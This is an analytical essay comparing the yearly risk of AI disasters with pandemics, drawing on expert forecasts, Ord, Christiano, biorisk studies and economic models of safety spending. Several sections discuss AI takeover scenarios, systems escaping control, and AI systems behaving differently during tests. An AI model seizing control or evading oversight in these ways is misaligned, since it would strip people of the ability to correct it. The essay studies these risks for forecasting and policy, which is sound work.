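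Two other flaws in the line's starting point have only a small effect on the estimate at 10 million deaths. The lower threshold counts damage as well as deaths, so the chance of an AI disaster with 50 deaths must be below 3.9%. The panel also made that forecast without specifying how fast AI would progress, while the forecasts at the other end of the line assume slow or rapid progress. Halving or doubling the starting point moves the estimate by only about a fifth, because 10 million deaths is much closer to the other end.

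The conversion also assumes a constant yearly chance. That is reasonable for the smaller disaster, since the panel's answers about timing give an average of 3% to 4% a year whether the period ends in 2031, 2035 or 2050. It is less reasonable for a global catastrophe because, if progress is rapid, the panel's forecasts imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that from 2050 to 2100. A crossing that holds for the next few decades might therefore not hold for the end of the century.

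The slope of the AI lines is a more serious problem. They fall by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 for each tenfold rise in deaths, which means a tail exponent between 0.18 and 0.27. That tail is far heavier than for nuclear accidents (about 0.55) or epidemics (0.6 to 0.7). If AI disasters started at 3.9% a year and then followed the nuclear exponent, one with 10 million deaths would occur about every 21,000 years and a global catastrophe every 240,000, and pandemics would remain more frequent at every size on the chart.

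titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that terrorism, unlike AI, has caused enough deaths to fit a useful trend. A trend fitted to AI deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people are worried about.

Whether AI overtakes pandemics therefore depends on whether the worst AI disasters are larger versions of the smaller ones. The experts' numbers make sense if the worst ones are a different kind of event. A system taking control away from people differs in kind from a power failure, so the chance of one need not follow from the chance of the other. Researchers who study extreme events call an outlier with its own cause a *dragon king*. If the panel had one in mind, the true AI curve would probably drop steeply after the first few thousand deaths and then stay almost flat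 until it reached a global catastrophe. The chance at 10 million deaths would then be barely above 0.04% to 0.2%, which is lower than the straight line gives. Pandemics would be further ahead of AI at COVID-19's scale, but the comparison at the scale of a global catastrophe would not change.

### Other rankings

Most published rankings put AI first, and most concern disasters at or beyond the far end of the chart. The best known is from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He gave unaligned AI about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics about 1 in 30, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000.

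That makes AI 1,000 times as likely a cause as natural pandemics. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the ratio in the 2022 tournament was 2 to 1 among superforecasters and 14 to 1 among experts. In the chart above, AI is the less likely cause of a disaster on COVID-19's scale. Much of the difference comes from the severity threshold, because even an extremely deadly disease would leave survivors, while an AI system that had taken control and acted to keep it might leave people no way to recover.

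Ord's low figure for natural pandemics also relies on humanity having survived disease for so long. He accepts that this record is weaker evidence for pandemics than for asteroids, because air travel and other changes have altered how diseases spread.

It isn't clear exactly what Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists several possibilities, including systems that don't try to follow their operators' wishes, systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes, and systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator. The first two are accidents and the third is misuse. Ord writes mainly about a system that seizes control, so most of the estimate is probably for accidents.

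Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA was surprised that Ord thought the error might be so small. Even if the estimate for AI were three times too high and the one for natural pandemics three times too low, AI would still be more than 100 times as likely a cause. The errors would have to reach a combined factor of 1,000 to reverse the order.

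Errors that large are possible, and when dangers are ranked by rough estimates, the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose five dangers each have a true probability of 1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The highest of the five will be an overestimate 31 times out of 32. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. It affects poorly understood dangers most, because their estimates have the widest errors, and AI is among the least understood. This doesn't prove that the estimate for AI is too high, since a poorly understood danger can also be worse than people think.

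Lower estimates of AI risk don't necessarily change the order either. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, less than a twentieth of Ord's figure for a somewhat broader outcome. But they put extinction from natural pathogens at 0.0018%, so they still considered AI about 200 times as likely to cause extinction.

Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, compared misaligned AI with pandemics, solar flares and super-volcanoes. They considered only catastrophes much larger than COVID-19, and concluded that AI most likely poses the highest risk of the four, ahead of natural and engineered pandemics combined. Misaligned AI is mainly an accident risk, so their ranking is closer than Ord's to a ranking of accidents. They also found AI the hardest of the four to predict, and called the whole literature speculative because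 none of these catastrophes has happened. They noted that AI might reduce some of the other risks, for example by helping prevent an engineered pandemic.

RAND's 2024 assessment of six hazards is sometimes treated as a ranking too, but Willis and colleagues did not order them by likelihood. They gave numbers where they thought the evidence allowed it:

- a volcanic supereruption has a yearly chance of 0.0067%, or one in about 15,000 years;
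- an asteroid that could devastate a country arrives about every 100,000 years, and one that could devastate the world about every 10 million;
- published estimates for a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%;
- warming of more than 4°C has a chance of less than 1%.

They gave no number for AI and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain". For pandemics, they found strong evidence that natural ones will become more frequent, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. On the chart, the AI panel's forecasts put the annual probability of a global catastrophe from AI at 6 to 31 times their figure for a supereruption. The simulated pandemic curve puts the probability of one from a respiratory disease slightly below that figure.

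Some critics would leave AI forecasts out of this comparison altogether. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long. But governments have to choose which dangers to prepare for, and they do little to prepare for an alien invasion, for example. A 10% chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but the essay argues that such a number is meaningless.

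This is a strong objection to the right-hand end of the AI curve, which is based only on opinions. It weakens the result for COVID-19's scale less, because even if the panel's 3.9% estimate for the smaller disaster were several times too low, probably only a modest share of those disasters would kill 10 million people. The estimate of the crossing point doesn't have a similar margin for error.

### The likeliest way to die

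In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier, went much further in a public lecture in Toronto, saying that for most of the audience, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported the remark. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) compared it with the three leading causes of death in the United States, which are heart disease, cancer and unintentional injuries.

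The probability that the remark needs is easy to work out. Let *q* be the chance that an AI accident eventually kills a given person, and let *s* be the share of ordinary deaths from the leading cause. If AI doesn't kill the person, which has a chance of 1 − *q*, the leading cause does so with probability *s*. AI is therefore the likeliest cause if *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *s*, which means

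*q* > *s*/(1 + *s*).

About 3.09 million people died in the United States in 2025, 694,708 of them from heart disease and 622,832 from cancer (Tsai, 2026, *Provisional Data*). In Canada, Statistics Canada attributes 26.2% of deaths in 2024 to cancer and 17.7% to heart disease.

| Ordinary cause of death | Share of deaths | Lifetime chance an AI accident must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, United States | 22.4% | 18.3% |
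| Cancer, Canada | 26.2% | 20.8% |
| Heart disease and cancer together, United States | 42.6% | 29.9% |
| Heart disease and cancer together, Canada | 43.9% | 30.5% |

The remark is therefore true if the typical listener has about a one-in-five chance of dying in an AI accident. That threshold is an average and varies somewhat with age and health. Older people have less time left in which an AI accident could kill them before something else does.

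The expert panel's forecasts don't reach that level. Even if every global catastrophe from AI killed everyone, the panel's highest forecast, which assumes rapid progress, would put each person's risk of dying in one by 2100 at only 10%. That figure includes misuse as well as accidents.

Christiano's own forecasts are much higher. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano called the chance of a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hopes governments will slow the companies down, but considers the risk exceptionally high even then. Such a takeover would be an accident unless somebody wanted it to happen.

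An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during one or soon afterwards. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which suggests that about half of takeovers would be that deadly. If that is still his view, the coin flip gives each listener roughly a 25% chance of dying, just enough to make the remark true.

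Christiano's overall estimate is lower than the coin flip. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and describes these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. Half of 15% is 7.5%, well short of one in five. For the remark to be true, the total chance of a takeover in a listener's lifetime would have to be around 40%, with much of the risk coming after 2029. He may well believe this, since he didn't limit the remark to three years.

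In mid-November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This need not be a big increase from 4%, which is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio.

Over a short period, an AI accident could be the likeliest cause of death at a much lower probability. Heart disease kills about 0.2% of Americans a year, or 0.6% in three years. An AI accident with a 7.5% chance of killing a given person by late 2029 would be more than ten times as likely to kill them in that time as heart disease, even though it might not be the likeliest cause over a lifetime. By the panel's forecasts, an AI accident would usually not be the likeliest cause even in the short run. The panel gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress. If that catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a given person's risk of dying in it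 would be only 0.1%.

Some researchers are more pessimistic about the coming year than Christiano. Dellinger quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will end people's normal lives within a year. That includes enslavement and the side effects of wars or released bioweapons, so it isn't a 20% chance of death. Dellinger also points out that some researchers who give such warnings work for nonprofits that need donations, and that urgency helps raise money. This is a reason to check their arguments, but it doesn't show that their estimates are too high.

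Christiano's September estimate would move the crossing on the chart to a much smaller size of disaster. A 7.5% chance over three years of a takeover that kills most people is about 2.6% a year, which is above the historical rate of pandemics like COVID-19 and about the same as the simulated rate of pandemics that kill 25 million people.

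## Why are the two risks hard to put on one scale?

The chart in the last section is based on three assumptions: pandemics and AI disasters are separate events, their yearly rates are steady, and both can be measured in deaths. These assumptions are only partly true. Except for the steady rates, they distort the comparison little at COVID-19's scale, but they matter more for the largest disasters.

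### Epidemics that belong to both sides

If someone uses an AI system to help start an epidemic, the deaths count toward both risks. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

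Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in tests in April 2025. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the experts put the risk at 1.25%. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if companies kept their strongest models private and hard to trick, and if the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

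Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a narrower estimate that covers only attacks by one person or a very small group. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from an estimated 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end matches the central estimate without such AI. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. Both studies are mainly about misuse rather than accidents.

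A later experiment suggests that a model's test score is a poor guide to what people can do with its help. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Among those who had only the internet, 6.6% finished the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use the AI models of summer 2025. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecasts had been 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

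These forecasters said 0.3% when they first answered, even though AI had already passed the test that led the earlier experts to say 1.5%. They were a different group and their question was slightly broader, but the gap suggests that 1.5% was too high for the models of 2025. The gap is less reassuring about today's models, which are more than a year newer.

One way to avoid counting these epidemics twice is to ask how likely they would be without AI. On the 2025 experts' figures, 0.3 percentage points of the 1.5% risk would exist without AI and count as pandemic risk. The other 1.2 points count as AI risk, from misuse. An epidemic would count as an AI accident only if a system that had escaped control released the pathogen itself. Williams suggests that some experts in the 2022 tournament may have had that possibility in mind.

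The 1.2 points are a lot for epidemics of that size. The straight lines in the last section imply a yearly chance of only 0.5% to 1% for *all* AI disasters with at least 100,000 deaths, so either the lines are too low there or the experts' 1.5% is too high. At COVID-19's scale, the overlap is much smaller. Righetti's central estimate is that a successful attack would kill 2.5 million people, with about a 5% chance of more than 10 million. Five percent of 1.0% is 0.05% a year, compared with 1.7% for pandemics in the historical record. Larger groups, governments and AI that helped discover new viruses would add to this.

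### Accidents in laboratories

A pandemic can also start by accident without AI, if a virus escapes from a laboratory. These escapes belong on the pandemic side of the comparison, but the historical record used so far ends in 1945 and the simulations don't include them.

Laboratories have many smaller accidents to learn from. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, more than two-thirds of which happened because staff didn't follow procedures correctly. To estimate the risk of a pandemic, analysts estimate how often a virus escapes and how likely an escape is to spread. Their answers differ enormously, as Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* describes.

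In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated that each laboratory working on dangerous, transmissible influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic. Such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, according to the summary in *Gain-of-Function Research*. Ron Fouchier, whose own laboratory did such work, replied that they had ignored its extra precautions (Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*). He expected a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

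| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of causing a pandemic, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One influenza laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | The same kind of work, with extra precautions | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in US research on pandemic pathogens | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| Lynn Klotz | Accidents in 14 laboratories that alter bird flu | About 0.5% |

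The US government commissioned the Gryphon estimate. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world and by two to include misuse, and got 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Without the doubling, the range for accidents alone is 0.008% to 0.4% a year. Even the top of that range would raise the historical rate of pandemics like COVID-19 by only about a quarter.

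The true figure may be higher. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, point out that Klotz's estimate covers only one class of pathogen and that the number of high-security laboratories has grown since. In their simulations of a virus like the original strain of COVID-19, one infected worker caused an outbreak of at least 50 infections 42% of the time. Testing staff once a week reduced that chance by 29% to 52%.

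Even without Fouchier's figure, the estimates for accidents worldwide vary by a factor of 50. One Gryphon report author told Undark that, as the report had explained, estimating the absolute risk was a bad idea because data on human error were too sparse. Estimates for AI accidents are based on even less evidence.

### Rates that change within months

The rate of new epidemics also changes, but usually over decades. According to the Center for Global Development's account of work by Madhav and colleagues, simulations can allow for this by modeling causes such as infections that jump from animals, travel patterns and armed conflict. An AI forecast can be out of date before publication, as happened with the forecast about the virology test.

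Suppose an expert gives a 3% chance of an AI disaster within five years. That estimate fits both a steady risk of 0.6% a year and a risk that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, reaching 1.6% in the fifth. If the risk of a pandemic is 1% a year, the steady AI risk is always smaller, while the growing one starts at a tenth of the pandemic risk and ends well above it.

A partial answer is to tie estimates to what AI systems can do rather than to a date. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method in which experts estimate each quantity in a risk model for several levels of AI ability. When a new system appears, testers measure its ability and look up the corresponding risk. Parry and colleagues' forecasters did something similar for the laboratory experiment, giving a 0.3% chance of a large outbreak if 5% of novices succeeded with AI's help, 0.7% if 25% did,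 and 1.3% if half did.

This works better for misuse than for accidents. The harm a terrorist can do with an AI system depends largely on the system's abilities, and testers can measure those. An escape also depends on whether the system would try, which tests may not show because the system might behave differently during them. The estimates can also become outdated, for example if laboratories or AI companies improve their defenses.

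Repeating the expert survey for every new model would be slow, so some researchers have AI models stand in for the experts. There is evidence that the models' estimates correlate highly with those of human experts, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls promising. But nobody has found a way to check such estimates against real outcomes, and groups of human experts disagree with one another, so agreement with one group is weak evidence that the models' estimates are accurate.

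### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The chance that matters is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

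where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it is, the second term alone is one in a million. The overall chance is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. More precise calculations within the same argument can't lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

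One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. If each is 99% reliable, all three are right only about 97% of the time.

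The effect can be large for an estimate as low as Fouchier's, which is one in 33 billion a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument is flawed, and that if it is, the true risk is 0.01% a year, the lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby gave. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, roughly 33,000 times his estimate. His estimate is sensible to use only if his argument is almost certain to be correct.

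The correction can also go the other way. In this table, the chance of catastrophe is always 0.1% if the argument is flawed:

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Overall, if 1 in 1,000 such arguments is flawed | Overall, if half are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.99% | 5.05% |

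Doubt about an argument moves a person's estimate toward what they would believe without it. This raises tiny estimates but lowers high ones, such as the AI panel's 10% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, unless the person would have given at least as high a probability without the argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny, so the usual objection to worrying about tiny probabilities doesn't apply. This doesn't show that the claimed probabilities are right.

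The philosopher David Thorstad argues that some arguments about the far future assign a claim a probability such as 1% mainly because no one can rule it out (Thorstad, 2025, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*). He objects that anyone can invent any number of extreme futures, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and since they can't all happen, most must have very low probabilities. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticizes, replied that he used 1% only to illustrate that an inconclusive case for a claim doesn't make its probability negligible. Both points are right, but neither establishes a specific probability, so a figure like 10% for AI needs its own evidence.

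Model error does affect the comparison with pandemics at the largest sizes. The simulated curve gives a 0.005% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, while the historical curve gives 0.1%. If one of the two is right, and there is a 10% chance that it is the historical one, the combined figure is 0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 0.1%, or about 0.015%, three times the simulated one. If that chance is above about 37%, the combined figure exceeds the 0.04% a year that the expert panel gave AI with slow progress, and pandemics become the more likely cause even at that size.

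The best way to guard against a flawed argument is to have a second one that doesn't share its weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is only a 1% chance that both are. Estimates for pandemics on COVID-19's scale come from historical records, simulations and a simple count, which have different weaknesses. Most AI forecasts come from people who have read the same arguments and often one another's answers, so five surveys provide much less evidence than five independent checks would.

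### Extinctions that nobody could record

Historians can describe the Black Death because most people survived it, but an extinction would leave nobody to describe it. In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom used the term *anthropic shadow* for the histories that nobody could look back on, and argued that it makes the past look safer than it was. They thought past frequencies deserved no confidence for events certain to wipe out humanity.

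Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes no difference. To see why, suppose a hazard has some fixed chance of striking in any century, and each strike has a 50% chance of ending humanity. People look back over 100 centuries and find five strikes. The obvious estimate is 5% a century, but perhaps the true chance is 10% and they were lucky.

If they take their survival for granted, the record favors the higher rate, because among worlds that survive, exactly five strikes are about 2.5 times as likely at 10% as at 5%. But their survival is also evidence. A world has an 8% chance of lasting 100 centuries at a 5% rate and only a 0.6% chance at 10%, which favors the lower rate by about 13 to 1. Together, the evidence favors 5% by about 5 to 1, so the obvious estimate was reasonable. Thomas adds that an observer on Mars, whose existence didn't depend on Earth's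 survival, should draw the same conclusion from the same record.

The opposing view is that survivors would look back on a lucky history however dangerous the world was. Tegmark and Bostrom argued this in 2005 about disasters that sterilize whole planets. The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas's answer, that they may, follows from the ordinary rules of probability, which require people to use everything they know.

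Even if he is wrong, the effect is large only for events that would probably kill everyone. If each strike had a 10% chance of ending humanity instead of 50%, and the true rate were 10% a century, survivors would typically observe a rate of about 9%. For a pandemic like COVID-19, the effect is practically zero, because billions of people survive.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of humanity's survival to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk. By the rule of three, 300,000 years without extinction gives an upper bound of about one in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% a century. The paper excludes dangers that people create because they are too new for the survival record to cover.

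### Harm without deaths, and deaths prevented

Some of the worst AI accidents might cause almost no deaths, such as AI systems taking control permanently but keeping people alive. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* notes that Ord's estimates include such outcomes. Christiano's 2023 figures imply that about half of AI takeovers would not kill most people. A chart of deaths would understate many of those takeovers or leave them out.

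Analysts can compare some harms in dollars, but there is no accepted dollar value for humanity losing control of its future. Righetti treats 12,000 additional expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Parry and colleagues count an outbreak as large if it kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, which implies $10 million per death. Analysts can use rates like these to add deaths to wrecked equipment and lost output. The rates don't cover loss of control, so it is better to report the probability of that outcome separately than to convert it into deaths.

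Death tolls also reflect how people respond. Without control measures, COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. Nobody has a similar figure for AI accidents, because there has been no disaster to respond to. It is unclear how much of a response AI forecasts already account for. Williams notes that participants in the 2022 tournament had to guess which policies governments would adopt.

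Forecasters can partly address this by estimating the risk twice, with and without safeguards. Safeguards cut the estimated risk by a factor of three in the 2025 study of epidemics, and roughly halved the estimated risk from misalignment in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. But those safeguards mostly make a disaster less likely to start, whereas the factor of eight measures what people achieved after the virus had begun to spread.

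Suppose people could also cut the deaths from every AI disaster by a factor of eight, and that the panel's forecasts had ignored this. A disaster that would have killed 80 million people would then kill 10 million, so the chance of at least 10 million deaths would fall to what the AI lines now give for 80 million. That is a drop from 0.14% to 0.08% a year with slow progress and from 0.45% to about 0.3% with rapid progress. Because the AI lines are so flat, even this very effective response would reduce the chance of a COVID-scale disaster by less than half. For pandemics, the same factor of eight reduces the chance of reaching a given intensity about fourfold.

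## How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses this as a benchmark. Many experts think AI has at least a 0.3% chance of killing everyone within a decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones's figures cover both misuse and accidents without separating them.

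Jones is cautious about relying on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. The 0.3% also counts people who died despite the precautions, whereas the country gave up the 4% to prevent other deaths. He therefore bases his argument mainly on the price people put on their own safety.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists call this total the *value of a statistical life*, the price of many small risks that add up to one expected death. They estimate it from wages in dangerous jobs or by asking people how much compensation they would want. US agencies use about $10 million when they set safety rules.

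At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since a 1% risk is a hundred times the risk in the example, and few people could pay $10 million to avoid certain death.

What people would pay to remove a risk is also not what they should spend, because the money may not remove it. In Jones's model, people should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by protecting their future as it would if they consumed it today. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this means

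*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With figures that Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and *s* is almost the same.

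### The full model

The rough formula treats effectiveness as a fixed number, although each extra dollar probably achieves less than the one before. In the full model, spending *x* leaves a risk of

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it arises once, after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones finds the best yearly spending over the ten years.

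| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Value of life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. By his approximation, the first dollar spent brings three dollars of benefit under the baseline assumptions, so nothing is worth spending if either the risk or the effectiveness of spending is five times lower.

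The later version of Jones's paper, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reported in an interview with Jones. In his May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) called a lower figure, a third of 1% of GDP or $100 billion, "easy to justify".

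### What the money has to achieve

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. The baseline, as Jones described it in slides from August 2025, assumes that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8% for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000.

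The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation measures spending as a share of income over ten years but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times too cheap. When both are in years, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety at baseline, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations have the same problem because they use the same model. The rough formula has it too. Its 1.8% is right for one year of spending, but over ten years it becomes 0.18% a year, which would still be about $56 billion a year for the United States.

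A simpler use of the same inputs is to calculate how much a program would have to reduce the risk to pay for itself. In the table, the program lasts ten years and only American lives count. The last two columns use the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, which cover both accidents and misuse, and spread the risk evenly over the years to 2100.

| Yearly spending, share of US GDP | Cost per American over ten years | Share of the risk it must remove if the risk is 1% | If it is 0.39% (AI experts) | If it is 0.05% (superforecasters) |
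|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of 1% (about $100 billion) | $2,800 | 3% | 7% | 58% |
| 1% | $8,500 | 9% | 22% | Impossible |
| 5% | $42,500 | 43% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 15.8% | $134,000 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Jones's $100 billion passes this test if it lowers a 1% risk to 0.97%. That seems achievable, because a field that starts with little money probably has some cheap improvements left, which the full model's assumption about a whole year's GDP doesn't account for. Under the superforecasters' estimate, the same spending would have to eliminate more than half of the risk. Counting lives in other countries would reduce the risk reduction needed in each case.

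The answer therefore depends on how effective safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls its productivity "one number that nobody knows". In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes a high value and models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get during 18 months of rapid progress, and the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%. If real safety research worked half as well, Jones's $100 billion would be easy to justify. But Gan took both the 75% and the productivity from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result isn't evidence that the research works.

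The risk is also a guess. Jones's 1% is well below the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but that survey also counted futures in which people survive but are disempowered. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. If some such systems would leave people alive, the risk of death is lower than the risk of losing control, and Jones's model puts a price only on death.

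### The same accounting for pandemics

For pandemics, the loss that spending might prevent is better known. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, combined the yearly chance of influenza pandemics of every size with the number of people each would kill, which gave an average of 720,000 deaths a year. They put the expected loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. Most earlier studies had left out the value of the lives and counted only lost income, which came to around $80 billion a year.

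About 95% of the expected deaths come from severe pandemics like the one in 1918, so most years would have almost none of this loss. Fan and colleagues call their estimates relatively crude, and they included only influenza. The $500 billion also can't be compared with Jones's figures, because it values each death at about $700,000. Richer people pay more to avoid a risk, so the method gives a lower value to deaths in poorer countries, where most of these would occur. At $10 million each, the same deaths would come to $7.2 trillion a year.

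Using expected deaths avoids this difficulty. For AI, a rough estimate is the Forecasting Research Institute panel's yearly chance of a global catastrophe multiplied by the 830 million deaths that define one.

| Source of the estimate | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Influenza pandemics (Fan and colleagues) | 720,000 |
| Respiratory pandemics (simulations by Madhav and colleagues) | At least 1.3 million |
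| AI catastrophes, slow progress (accidents and misuse) | At least 330,000 |
| AI catastrophes, rapid progress (accidents and misuse) | At least 1.7 million |

By this measure the two risks are about equal, even though a disaster on COVID-19's scale is much more likely to be a pandemic than an AI accident. All of the AI deaths come from the part of the AI curve that is based only on opinion.

Even if AI accidents and pandemics caused equal losses, they would justify equal budgets only if spending were equally effective against both. Vaccines and disease surveillance have a long track record, while nobody has yet tested a safety method on an AI system able to cause a catastrophe.

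### What people spend now

The National Academy of Medicine's *High-Level Summary of Recommendations and Enabling Actions* (2025), which presents an independent panel's advice to the G20 group of large economies, describes government spending on pandemic preparedness as "not well tracked". It recommends that each country spend at least 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP a year, which would be $31 billion to $62 billion for the United States, and that international funding reach at least $15 billion a year.

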